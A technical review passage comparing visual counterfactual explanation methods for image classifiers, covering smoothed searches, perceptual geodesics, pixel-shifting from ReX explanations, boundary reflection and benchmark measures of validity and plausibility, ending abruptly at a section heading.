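The main idea of SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer) is to follow the classifier's broad trends and ignore its local irregularities. In the face example, suppose the search uses the average score over all head angles within 1 unit of the current one. This window is 2 units wide and contains the whole 0.2-unit band, so the band lowers the average by only 4 × 0.2/2 = 0.4. The smoothed score in the middle of the band is 1.6 instead of −2. Turning the head no longer flips the decision, so the search has to change the mouth.

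Averaging over the neighbours of a real image at every step would take too much computation. Instead, Bender and colleagues distil the classifier once into a smoother network. They train it to match the classifier on altered images, including adversarial examples and blends of two photographs, and they use softened labels and smoother activation functions. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Change the image along the smoothed network's gradient, computed through a diffusion model.
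2. Block changes that an earlier counterfactual for the same image already used, so that the next one shows something different.
3. Restore original pixels to keep the edit sparse.
4. Run the original classifier, and stop once its score for the old class falls below a threshold.

The smoothed network steers the search, but the original classifier determines whether the decision has flipped.

To see what each part contributes, the team removed them one at a time on Square. They also measured gain, the share of the classifier's errors that disappears after retraining on the counterfactuals:

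gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (error rate before).

The accuracy is measured on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the retraining, which a simulated expert with access to the correct answers supervises. For instance, if deleting the copyright tag changes the classifier's prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling", the expert still labels the edited face "smiling", and it joins the training set with that label.

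| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Flips that carried over | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Without smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Without the generator | 48.5% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| Without restoring pixels or penalising their change | 100% | 93.6% | 68.7% |
| Without blocking earlier changes | 98.0% | 89.0% | 89.9% |

Smoothing was necessary for finding more than a few flips, since the flip rate without it was only 2%. Bender and colleagues explain that the search otherwise gets stuck on plateaus or in local minima of the classifier. They introduced smoothing to avoid unrepresentative flips, but with so few flips to compare, the ablation provides almost no evidence of whether it does.

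The version without the generator still followed the smoothed network, but more than half of its flips did not carry over, so smoothing evidently cannot replace a generator. The low rates for DiME on Square and the tagged faces suggest that using a generator does not remove the need for smoothing, although DiME differs from SCE in other ways too. The ablation also covers only one very simple data set.

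### Is the smoothed copy still the same classifier?

A smoothed copy is a different model from the one under study, so its gradient may point to features that the original does not use. SCE's last step partly addresses this objection, because it accepts only counterfactuals that flip the original classifier's decision. But many different changes can usually flip that decision, and the copy influences which of them the reader sees.

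In the face example, the smoothed search would never reveal the band of head angles, although the classifier does misjudge 2% of smiling faces there. That is fine for someone who wants to know how the classifier usually decides, but an auditor looking for failures would miss a fault. The copy is also trained on adversarial examples, so it may do what adversarially trained classifiers do and ignore faint patterns that the original uses on ordinary images.

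The carry-over test favours this approach. The test's second network is a distilled copy of the classifier, and SCE's search already requires its images to work with another distilled copy, whereas ACE, DiME and FastDiME use only the original classifier.

The test also favours images that go well past the decision boundary. The two networks' boundaries never coincide exactly, so an edit that changes the right feature just enough to flip the original may fail on the copy. Bender, Kunz and colleagues describe a related problem with classifiers that rely about equally on two features. If an edit changes only one of them, the other still supports the old class, and the flip becomes "a coin toss". An edit to one feature can therefore do worse than an edit to both.

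Two findings suggest that this bias alone does not explain SCE's results. ACE uses no smoothed copy, yet 98.0% of its flips on ordinary smiles carried over, compared with 92.6% of SCE's. Gain, which does not depend on a second network, also favours SCE. For the ResNet-18 with the copyright tag, the gain was 69.6% with SCE's counterfactuals, 37.8% with ACE's, 8.3% with FastDiME's and 3.0% with DiME's. Some of that advantage may come from SCE's more varied images, which give the expert more to correct.

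### Flips that carry over without explaining much

Some adversarial patterns fool several networks at once and so pass the carry-over test. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish these patterns from meaningful edits. In a random sample of SCE's edited faces, they found that many flips came from masks and textures that no longer looked like parts of a face. They believe such edits help explain SCE's high scores. They were promoting a newer method, but their first author was also first author of the paper that introduced SCE.

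The original SCE paper had presented some strange edits more favorably. On one face, SCE changed the classifier's prediction from smiling to not smiling in two ways, by covering the smile with heavy make-up and by drawing a black outline around the face without touching the smile. Bender and colleagues presented the pair as a sign of the method's diversity. The outline may be something the classifier really uses, or a pattern that happens to fool it. Adding similar outlines to other photographs would help to tell which.

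An edit can also carry over to a second network because it changes too much. Bender, Kunz and colleagues tested a diffusion autoencoder on a hair-colour task in which blond hair correlates with being female. The autoencoder changes hair colour, gender and make-up together. On average, 95.4% of its flips carried over, but the gain was only 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points over four runs. A second network will almost certainly respond to at least one of the three changes, but the image does not show which one mattered.

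For these reasons, Bender, Kunz and colleagues now give gain the most weight, arguing that a classifier learns nothing from a meaningless edit. They concede that gain is a coarse measure that depends on who labels the images, and that a blinded study with human judges is still missing.

A flip that carries over can also hide a shortcut. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, divide the classifier's internal features into causes of the correct label and spurious ones, then penalise edits that change the spurious ones. They acknowledge that the classifier may rely on spurious features, but consider edits to them less useful. If the method worked as intended on the tagged faces, it would leave the tag alone and change the mouth until the decision flipped. The image could be realistic and the flip could carry over to any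 number of copies without the reader ever learning about the tag.

### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Most searches start at the original image and stop at or soon after the first flip they find, which may be a local quirk. Zaher and colleagues try to avoid such quirks with Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), which starts with a path of images from the original to a real image of the target class, then brings the far end closer to the original.

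A geodesic is the shortest path under a given measure of distance. PCG measures distance by the features of an adversarially robust network. Let x₀ be the original image, x_T the end of the path and hₖ the output of the robust network's k-th selected layer. The energy of the path is

E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/δt) ‖hₖ(xᵢ₊₁) − hₖ(xᵢ)‖²,

where δt = 1/T is the spacing of the points and wₖ is one divided by the number of values in the layer, so that large layers do not dominate. Squaring the differences penalises sudden jumps. If a feature has to change by 10, one jump contributes 100 to the sum, while ten steps of 1 contribute only 10.

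The search has two phases:

1. For 200 steps, both ends stay fixed, for instance at a cat and a real dog. The optimiser moves the images in between to lower E, using a GAN to generate every image on the path.
2. For another 300 steps, the far end can move, and the optimiser minimises E + λL, where L is the classification loss at that end. The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and increases fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, PCG looks along the path for images that the classifier already assigns to the target class, makes the one closest to the original the new end, and fills in the shortened path with new points.

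With the rising λ schedule, 95% of the final images were still in the target class, at an LPIPS of 0.21 from the originals. With λ fixed at 0.0001, the images stayed closer to the originals (an LPIPS of 0.05), but only 37% were still in the target class. With λ fixed at 4, 87% were still in the target class, but the images were further from the originals (an LPIPS of 0.51).

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other searches inside the same generator. REVISE penalises differences between pixels, and VSGD uses only the classification loss. RSGD and RSGD-C adapt an approach that Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2026) had tested on tabular data in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*. Both account for the curvature of the generator's manifold, but RSGD measures distance in pixels and RSGD-C measures it in the features of the classifier under study.

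Two of the measures in the comparison use robust networks. Robust FID is the usual Fréchet Inception Distance with an adversarially trained network in place of the ordinary one. The semantic margin takes an image's average distance from its 16 nearest training images outside the target class and subtracts its average distance from the 16 nearest within it. A positive margin means that the image lies closer to its new class. The results are for photographs of animal faces:

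| Method | Flip rate | FID (lower is better) | Robust FID (lower is better) | Semantic margin (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| VSGD | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

The flip rates are all high. REVISE flipped the most decisions and also stayed closest to the originals by Euclidean pixel distance (0.73, against 1.14 for PCG). It looks best on both of these standard measures, but its negative margin means that its images were still closer to other classes than to the target. Ordinary FID also understates the differences between methods. RSGD-C trails PCG by 4.4 points on FID but by 19.2 on the robust version. Zaher and colleagues conclude that many of the images from the competing methods are adversarial, including some from RSGD and RSGD-C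 that look realistic.

PCG has an advantage on the robust measures because it minimises distances in a robust network. The researchers used a different robust network for the margin, but the two may score images similarly because both were trained to resist adversarial examples on ImageNet. PCG also leads on ordinary FID and LPIPS (0.24, against 0.59 for the next-best method), so this advantage probably does not explain the whole result. The size of the margin is less certain, because a separate test of PCG's default layers gave 0.42 instead of 0.74, though this is still far above the other methods.

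Starting from a real dog also helps the margin, since a method could get an excellent margin by returning that dog unchanged, which would explain nothing about the cat. To check how much the starting dog matters, Zaher and colleagues ran PCG with 15 different target images for each original. For cats turned into dogs, the average distance between the 15 results was about a fifth of the typical distance between two dog photographs. The final image therefore depends much more on the cat than on the dog.

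PCG gives less information about which features the classifier uses. The classifier affects the search only through the loss at the end of the path and the choice of new end points, while the robust network determines which paths count as short. Along a path from cat to dog, the ears, muzzle and fur all change together, so a classifier that used only the ears would also flip, and the image would not show that the muzzle was irrelevant. The experiments used images of animals, human faces and plant leaves with no deliberately added shortcut, so they do not show whether PCG would expose one.

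## Building the change without an image generator

Suppose a generator edits a healthy brain scan until the classifier labels it diseased, adding a bright spot and darkening the skull. The classifier may respond only to the spot, and the generator may have darkened the skull because it learned from scans with darker skulls. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another. A reader can't easily tell which parts of the edit come from the classifier, which from the generator and which from quirks of the search.

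*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* gives an example in which three searches turn a handwritten 9 into a 7. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, made with a generator, looked far more plausible. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a 7, so the change in prediction alone could not show which image best reflected what the classifier had learned.

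### Copying regions from another photograph

An early alternative takes the new content from a real photograph. To explain why a classifier labels a photograph as a crested auklet and not a red-faced cormorant, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, choose a second photograph that it labels as a cormorant. They then look for the fewest regions of the second photograph that would change the first one's label if copied into it.

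The copying happens inside the network. A convolutional classifier turns an image into a grid of cells, each with a list of features for one part of the image, and computes the class scores from this grid. If F and F′ are the grids of the two photographs, the edited grid is

F* = (1 − a) ∘ F + a ∘ PF′,

where P rearranges the cells of F′, and a is 1 for each cell to replace and 0 for the rest. The symbol ∘ multiplies each cell by its own entry. Testing every combination would take too long, so the method makes one replacement at a time. For birds the grid is 7 × 7, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible first replacements. The method keeps the one that most raises the probability of the target class and repeats until the decision flips.

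Handwritten digits took 2.67 replacements on average. Birds took 7.4 when the researchers picked the target species at random, and 5.3 when they picked a similar one. The chosen cells lay on the bird 97% of the time, but showed the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) later required matching parts. This made the explanations 27% more semantically consistent, and the paper's search was about ten times as fast. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) criticises earlier region-swapping searches for still covering every cell of the grid.

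Goyal and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design because they come directly from the classifier. However, the decision flips on the edited grid, not on an edited photograph. The paper's pasted photographs are only illustrations, and one puts the second bird's long legs where the first bird's head should be. A mixed grid may not correspond to any possible image, so a flipped decision on the grid does not guarantee that the decision would also flip on the pasted photograph.

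The explanations may still help people learn. Goyal and colleagues taught 26 graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart. Test accuracy was 78.8% with these explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 71.1% with neither. The evidence is weak, since the advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%.

### Shifting pixels towards known evidence

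Kelly and colleagues also use real images of the target class, but they change pixels, so they can run the classifier on the finished image. They first build a library of explanations with a tool called ReX. For each training image that the classifier labels as diseased, ReX searches for a small set of pixels that is sufficient to produce this label when every other pixel is set to a fixed masking value, usually 0.

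ReX divides the image into four parts, masks every combination of them, and subdivides the parts that preserve the classifier's answer. It repeats this from different random divisions, ranks the pixels by how much they contributed, and restores them in that order until the classifier gives its original answer. A "complete" explanation must also be necessary, meaning that masking those pixels alone changes the answer.

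To explain a scan that the classifier calls healthy, the method then works as follows:

1. Find the diseased image with the smallest Euclidean distance from the scan.
2. List the pixel values in that image's explanation, without duplicates and in order of size.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, either at the centre of the explanation or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. Shift the pixels in the rectangle towards the nearest values on the list and run the classifier. If the decision does not flip, shift them further, up to a set distance from the original.
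5. If that fails, try a larger rectangle.
6. After a flip, smooth the edges of the changed area.

The method returns nothing if no rectangle works. Once the library exists, the same scan always gives the same result, because the search involves no random sampling.

The second step discards the arrangement of the pixels, so the healthy scan receives the brightness values of a tumour but not its shape or texture. ReX showed that the pixels were sufficient in their original positions, which does not make each value evidence of disease on its own.

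The library also depends on unrealistic images. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, acknowledge that nearly every masked image ReX creates is out-of-distribution. They find it reassuring that classifiers still give sensible answers and that the selected pixels almost always overlap the human-drawn outline of the object. *3D ReX* (2025) cites similar agreement for brain tumours with a masking value of 0, but notes that the choice of a meaningful masking value is open to debate.

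### Tests on brain scans and skin lesions

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. Existing classifiers had labelled all of them negative, in some cases wrongly. The generative baselines were GANterfactual, which uses a GAN, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model. A third baseline, naive pasting, copied the explanation of the nearest diseased image straight into the healthy one.

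An edited image counted as a success only if it flipped the decision and stayed within a given distance of the original. The version with complete explanations did best at short distances:

| | Brain scans | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 85% | 67% |
| Limit on LPIPS | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Limit on 1 − structural similarity | 0.20 | 0.21 |

On the brain scans, the GAN flipped most decisions, but none of its images stayed within even the loosest limits on pixel distance, which were larger than the distance between 99% of pairs of images in the data set. The diffusion model also flipped decisions, but changed the images much more than the new method did. On skin lesions, both generative methods and naive pasting with complete explanations overtook the new method once the limits allowed larger changes. In the published examples, naive pasting replaced the entire lesion.

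The GAN's edited images also resembled one another much more than the originals did. This supports the objection to generators, since the GAN seems to have applied nearly the same transformation to every patient. But both generators used default training settings, and the skin data set contains only 1,250 images, so better-trained generators might do better.

Measuring success at short distances also favours methods designed to make small changes. The comparison included neither an ordinary adversarial attack, which would probably do better still, nor rectangles filled with arbitrary values, which would have shown whether the library of explanations contributes anything. Kelly and colleagues did not report a non-adversarial rate (the share of flips that carry over to a second network), and they leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find the images useful.

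### Reflecting features across the decision boundary

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, calculate the change from the decision boundary itself. Their method, Mirror-CFE, takes the feature vector z from which the classifier computes its class scores. These scores are linear in z, so the boundary between the original class and the target class is flat and satisfies w·z + b = 0. Here w and b are the target's weights and bias minus those of the original class. Mirror-CFE treats the boundary as a mirror and moves z straight through it:

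z_k = z − 2k(w·z + b) w/‖w‖².

At k = 0.5 the point is on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the reflection of z. The paper's formula divides by ‖w‖ only once, which is correct only if w has length 1. Suppose the target's score starts 2 points below the original class's score. At k = 0.6 it is 0.4 points ahead, and at k = 1 it is 2 points ahead. With two classes, the target's probability rises from 12% to 60% and then 88%.

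So far the result is a feature vector, which is a list of numbers. To turn it into an image, Mirror-CFE needs a decoder, which Chowdhury and colleagues train partly like a GAN. The feature vector lacks fine detail, so the decoder also receives features from the classifier's earlier layers, and a heatmap limits where those features can change.

Mirror-CFE avoids a separate encoder but still needs a generator. The classifier alone determines the reflected point, but the decoder affects the image the reader sees. When Chowdhury and colleagues penalised distance from the original image, the decoder learned to flip decisions with invisible noise. They replaced this penalty with one that keeps distances between images roughly proportional to distances between feature vectors.

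The tests used handwritten digits, clothing, blood cells and faces with open or closed mouths. The table compares the first image past the boundary and the full reflection with C3LT, an older method that uses a pretrained generator. The figures in brackets are flip rates after blurring the images, which is meant to remove adversarial noise.

| Data set | First flip | Full reflection | C3LT | FID, in the same order |
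|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100% (99%) | 100% (99%) | 100% (79%) | 3.25, 3.20, 8.95 |
| Clothing | 99% (99%) | 99% (96%) | 100% (87%) | 2.80, 4.40, 11.55 |
| Blood cells | 99% (99%) | 99% (98%) | 99% (99%) | 86.02, 132.93, 96.03 |
| Faces | 94% (87%) | 94% (89%) | 100% (81%) | 8.78, 8.97, 35.28 |

Mirror-CFE's images were more realistic than C3LT's by this measure, except for full reflections of blood cells. For full reflections of clothing, the paper reports a flip rate of 95% under the same settings.

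Surviving the blur test is weak evidence that a flip is not adversarial. On both data sets, 99% of first flips survived the blur, even though Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the first flips in their blood-cell example and most of their clothing examples look adversarial. So did 99% of the blood-cell flips produced by PGD, a standard adversarial attack. The full reflections show clearer features of the target class, but they also change more of the image.

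Chowdhury and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing the classifier's confidence on the finished image with the confidence calculated from the reflected features. The average difference was at most 2.4 percentage points on the three data sets where they reported it. However, they trained the decoder to make these confidences match, and it could do so through either meaningful changes or adversarial noise.

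### Does an audit need realistic images?

Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit does not need clinically plausible images. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An audit asks how the classifier decides, not what a disease looks like.
2. The classifier's response to an altered image is a fact about how it decides, even if the image is unrealistic.
3. The closest image that flips the decision, built from evidence the classifier has used before, shows what it needed in order to decide differently.
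4. Requiring clinical realism could hide a fault, such as a change unrelated to disease that makes the classifier report disease.
5. An audit therefore needs a flip and closeness to the original, but not clinical realism.

The opposing argument starts from how people use the classifier:

1. In use, the classifier receives real images.
2. Two classifiers can agree on real images and respond differently to unrealistic ones.
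3. An explanation based on unrealistic images can therefore differ between two classifiers that behave identically in use.
4. Such an explanation may say little about either classifier's behaviour in use.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, using a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new version made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, but the Shapley value for sex was now zero when they computed it from unrealistic combinations of features. When they used realistic combinations, the two versions had similar explanations. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a more extreme case, in which models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race, could be altered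 to hide this from the explanation.

These examples concern tabular data and Shapley values, but the reasoning also applies to counterfactual images. Wachter and colleagues had already argued that whether a counterfactual comes from a "possible world" matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. For Bender and colleagues, a faithful counterfactual must be realistic. Realistic images close to it must also get the new class, and the change must run perpendicular to the local decision boundary.

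Kelly and colleagues' argument is weakest where it treats a flipped decision as evidence of how the classifier normally decides. An adversarial example is close to the original image and flips the decision. Its effect is a fact about the classifier, but it need not show what drives decisions on ordinary images. Taking the values from earlier explanations is supposed to close this gap, but the method keeps only their brightness.

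The opposing argument does not establish that altered scans must be clinically realistic. An altered scan can resemble what the classifier might well receive even if it doesn't show a believable disease. Two hypothetical classifiers illustrate the difference. One has learned to report disease whenever a certain scanner mark is present, and the other reports disease when someone adds a meaningless grey patch that never occurs in real scans.

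| | Adding the scanner mark | Adding the grey patch |
|---|---|---|
| Small change that flips the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Shows a believable disease | No | No |
| Could occur in use | Yes | No |
| Helps explain decisions on real scans | Yes | No |

Both edits would pass a test that requires an edited image to stay close to the original and flip the classifier's prediction, and both would fail a test of clinical realism. The only test that separates them correctly is whether such a scan could occur.

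DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a real counterpart to the scanner mark. They trained classifiers on chest X-rays in the same way as published COVID-19 detectors, and the classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps often highlighted laterality markers, the labels for the patient's left or right side. When the team swapped markers between positive and negative X-rays, a marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. Both swaps changed the odds more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

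This audit did not need to depict believable lung disease, as Kelly and colleagues would expect. But it used real markers on real X-rays and included a control, so it showed more than it would have by just finding an image close to the original that changed the classification. Kelly and colleagues' method might find such a marker if ReX's explanation were centred on it, but the method would transfer the marker's brightness and not the shape of the letter.

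Generators do not necessarily hide this kind of fault. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a GAN to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa, and it often added or removed markers. But the GAN had learned how the two groups of images differed, so the swaps were still needed to show that the classifiers used the markers. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates counterfactuals without the classifier so that its shortcuts have less influence on the images. That may suit a study of the disease, but an auditor is looking for those shortcuts.

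Jain and colleagues measured a real counterpart to the grey patch, called missingness bias. When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern. These predictions show how the model reacts to black patches and reveal little about how it recognises flatworms. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to predict "dog" when an image contains many black pixels, which would distort the explanation of its prediction for a real dog photograph.

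Whether a patch is irrelevant depends on where people use the classifier. If a hospital covers patients' names with grey boxes, the classifier's reaction to grey is a fault that affects real decisions, and an audit should report it. Even if no such boxes occur, a security test might check for this reaction, because an attacker could add a grey box.

In Kelly and colleagues' altered brain scans, a brightened area might resemble a tumour closely enough to trigger the features the classifier uses on real patients, or it might be an artefact that happens to flip the decision. Researchers could investigate which is true by applying the same brightness change elsewhere in the scan and by comparing the classifier's responses to real scans with and without similar bright areas.

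## What comparisons of counterfactual methods show

A paper that introduces a counterfactual method usually compares it with a few older ones, using data and measures its authors chose. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* noted in 2023 that evaluations of counterfactual images varied widely and often consisted of inspecting individual examples. For data described by attributes, the *CEL* benchmark now runs 14 methods under the same conditions on 18 data sets.

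Kareem and colleagues tested five counterfactual methods on the same nine image classifiers. Six of these networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, and three classify small photographs from CIFAR-10. For 100 images, they tried to reach every possible target class with each method, so a 7 had to become a 0, a 1, a 2 and so on.

### What the five methods optimise

Two of the methods come from Alibi, a widely used software toolkit, and change pixels directly. The other three search the codes z of a GAN, G.

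| Method | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| alibi-CF | (target probability − desired probability)² + λ × sum of absolute pixel changes |
| Min-Edit | ‖class probabilities of G(z) − desired probabilities‖² |
| C-Min-Edit | λ × the same loss as Min-Edit + distance between the hidden features of G(z) and those of the original, with λ rising during the search |
| PIECE | ‖hidden features of G(z) − an edited list of hidden features‖² |
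| alibi-Proto-CF | prediction loss + penalties on the size of the change + autoencoder loss + distance to a prototype of the target class |

alibi-CF is roughly the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed. alibi-Proto-CF adds an autoencoder, which penalises images that it cannot rebuild, and a prototype, which is an average of encoded examples of the target class. Despite its name, Min-Edit has no penalty for the size of the edit. It only starts from the code of the original image.

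PIECE needs more explanation. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, based it on a habit in human reasoning. Told that Bill died in a crash while driving home by an unusual route, people tend to say that he might have lived if he had taken his normal one. PIECE likewise looks for whatever is unusual about an image from the point of view of the target class, and makes it normal:

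1. Collect the training images that the classifier assigns to the target class. For each unit i in the last hidden layer, estimate the probability θᵢ that it is active, and the distribution of its values when it is.
2. Mark a unit as exceptional if its value in the image under study has a probability below 5% under that model.
3. Set the exceptional units to their expected values for the target class, but only where this brings the classifier closer to the new decision.
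4. Search the GAN's codes for an image whose hidden features match the edited list.

Suppose a unit is active in 98% of the images that the classifier calls an 8, but inactive in the digit under study. The unit has only a 2% probability of being inactive for that class, so it counts as exceptional. If it supports the class "8", PIECE raises its activation to the expected value.

Step 4 searches for an image that matches the features, without checking the classifier's decision. If the GAN cannot produce an image with those features, the classifier may still assign the closest match to the original class.

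### Reaching every class or just one

Kareem and colleagues report how many attempts reached the requested class and how many images reached at least one of their nine targets.

| Method | MNIST, all targets | MNIST, at least one | CIFAR-10, all targets | CIFAR-10, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Min-Edit | 61.7% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 99.0% |
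| alibi-CF | 60.6% | 76.6% | 91.7% | 100% |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 67.2% | 100% | 65.8% | 100% |

alibi-Proto-CF never failed completely on any image, but on both data sets it missed about three targets in nine. On MNIST, PIECE reached fewer than three targets per image on average. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of 27.2%, about 94% of the images would have reached at least one class (1 − 0.728⁹). The actual figure was 78.8%, so PIECE's failures cluster on certain images or networks.

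Kenny and Keane had written that PIECE "never failed to generate the desired counterfactual". Their choice of targets helps reconcile that claim with the newer result. For a misclassified image, they used the correct class. For a correctly classified one, they pushed the GAN's code away from the current class and used the first new class the classifier reported. They also warned that a search for a class fixed in advance can get stuck, and most attempts in the newer test used fixed targets. Easier targets don't fully explain the difference, because PIECE reached none of the nine other classes for about a fifth of the MNIST images.

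Which rate matters depends on the question. An auditor who asks what would change a decision can accept a counterfactual from any new class, but a user who asks why the classifier labeled an image 7 rather than 3 needs a counterfactual labeled 3. For that user, the rate for all targets matters.

PIECE's rates on MNIST also varied widely between pairs of digits. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Kareem and colleagues attribute such differences to how similar the classes are. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both directions, yet PIECE turned a 9 into a 4 in only 33% of attempts.

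### Why attempts fail

Many runs reached their iteration limit. When Kareem and colleagues excluded unsuccessful runs that had timed out, PIECE's success rate rose from 57% to 78% for turning a 4 into a 9 and from 9% to 17% for turning a 7 into a 6. They suspect that the settings of the three GAN methods restricted the search too much, because the loss sometimes kept rising as if the search were stuck. Bugs in the original code could also make a method return a wrong image before reaching the limit.

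Excluding timeouts, nearly all the images that the two Alibi methods returned were in the requested class. The nine exceptions all came from alibi-CF on one MNIST network.

That network also distorts the comparison because alibi-CF failed on it for almost every image and target. The team had converted the network's weights between software libraries. If the network accounted for a sixth of the MNIST attempts and none succeeded, alibi-CF's success rate on the other five networks was about 73%. That is higher than any method's overall rate on MNIST, so a technical fault may have kept alibi-CF from ranking near the top.

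The Alibi and GAN methods also ran on different copies of the networks. Every network had to be built twice, once in each software library, and on CIFAR-10 the two copies differed in accuracy by up to about five percentage points. Gemou and colleagues found a much smaller difference in accuracy alongside a 65-point difference in flip rate. Comparisons within each group are therefore safer. C-Min-Edit reached far more MNIST targets than PIECE with the same networks and the same kind of generator, and alibi-CF reached far more CIFAR-10 targets than alibi-Proto-CF.

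In Kareem and colleagues' table, C-Min-Edit did well at producing valid counterfactuals, but PIECE produced them at the lowest rate of any method on MNIST and the second lowest on CIFAR-10. Kareem and colleagues nonetheless conclude that methods like C-Min-Edit and PIECE gave strong results on this measure.

Class pairs also matter outside images. In *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026) found that on recordings of hand movements, two gradient methods changed the classifier's prediction in 84% and 83% of attempts, often by leaving the data manifold. Two methods that inserted segments of other recordings succeeded in 19% and 30% of attempts and almost never crossed the boundaries between certain classes.

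### Four measures of plausibility

Kareem and colleagues scored the images with three existing measures of plausibility and added one of their own. Two of the existing ones, IM1 and IM2, rely on autoencoders. An autoencoder trained only on 3s rebuilds a 3 well and other digits badly, so its error indicates how much an image looks like a 3. IM1 compares two such errors for the counterfactual image x′:

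IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_target(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_original(x′)‖² + ε),

where AE_target knows only the new class, AE_original knows only the old one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better. Because IM1 is a ratio, a flaw that both autoencoders fail to rebuild may hardly count against the image. Suppose a method turns a 7 into a 3, and a patch of checkerboard in the corner adds 6 to both errors:

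| Image | Error, trained on 3s | Error, trained on 7s | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Clear 3 with a checkerboard corner | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 7 with invisible noise | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |

IM1 correctly penalises the adversarial 7 but still gives the damaged 3 a good score. Pure noise that both autoencoders reconstruct equally badly would score about 1, a better score than the clean-looking 7 gets.

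IM2 compares the output of the target's autoencoder with that of an autoencoder trained on all classes:

IM2 = ‖AE_target(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / (Σ|x′| + ε).

Lower IM2 scores are again better. Because IM2 divides the discrepancy by the image's total brightness, a bright image can score better than a dark one with the same discrepancy. Kareem and colleagues cite earlier findings that IM2 is hard to interpret and does not clearly separate out-of-distribution images from others.

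The measure called implausibility is the average distance from x′ to a sample of real training images of the target class:

implausibility = (1/N) Σ dist(x′, xⱼ).

When implausibility is measured as a distance from real images, lower is better. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which trains classifiers to have more plausible counterfactuals, therefore counts a fall of about 6% on MNIST as an improvement. Kareem and colleagues replaced the distance with structural similarity, so a higher "implausibility" in their results means that an image is more like the real ones.

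Their own addition is Moran's I, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring places have similar values. For an image with n pixels,

I = (n/W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the mean pixel value, wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixel j is one of the eight pixels surrounding pixel i and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the weights. Smooth shapes score close to 1 and random noise close to 0. In one example, a 7 had a score of 0.72 before editing. The GAN methods' attempts to turn it into a 3 scored between 0.69 and 0.73, and alibi-Proto-CF's scored 0.45, mainly because of a checkerboard pattern in one corner.

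Kareem and colleagues say that perfectly separated pixels score −1. But when each pixel is compared with its eight neighbours, a checkerboard of single pixels scores close to 0, because four neighbours have the opposite colour and the four diagonal ones share its colour. The measure can still show that such a pattern is much rougher than a real digit, but it cannot distinguish the pattern from noise.

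Moran's I also does not depend on the class. A smooth smudge can score as well as a clear 3, and so can the original 7 with a little invisible noise. Kareem and colleagues propose it as a diagnostic for filtering out certain bad images, and it is better suited to that than to ranking methods. They also tried the change in Moran's I from the original to the edited image. This change is zero for an unedited image, so it favors small edits, and alibi-CF had the best score on both data sets. They found Moran's I itself more informative.

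### The measures disagree

These are the averages on MNIST for images that reached the requested class:

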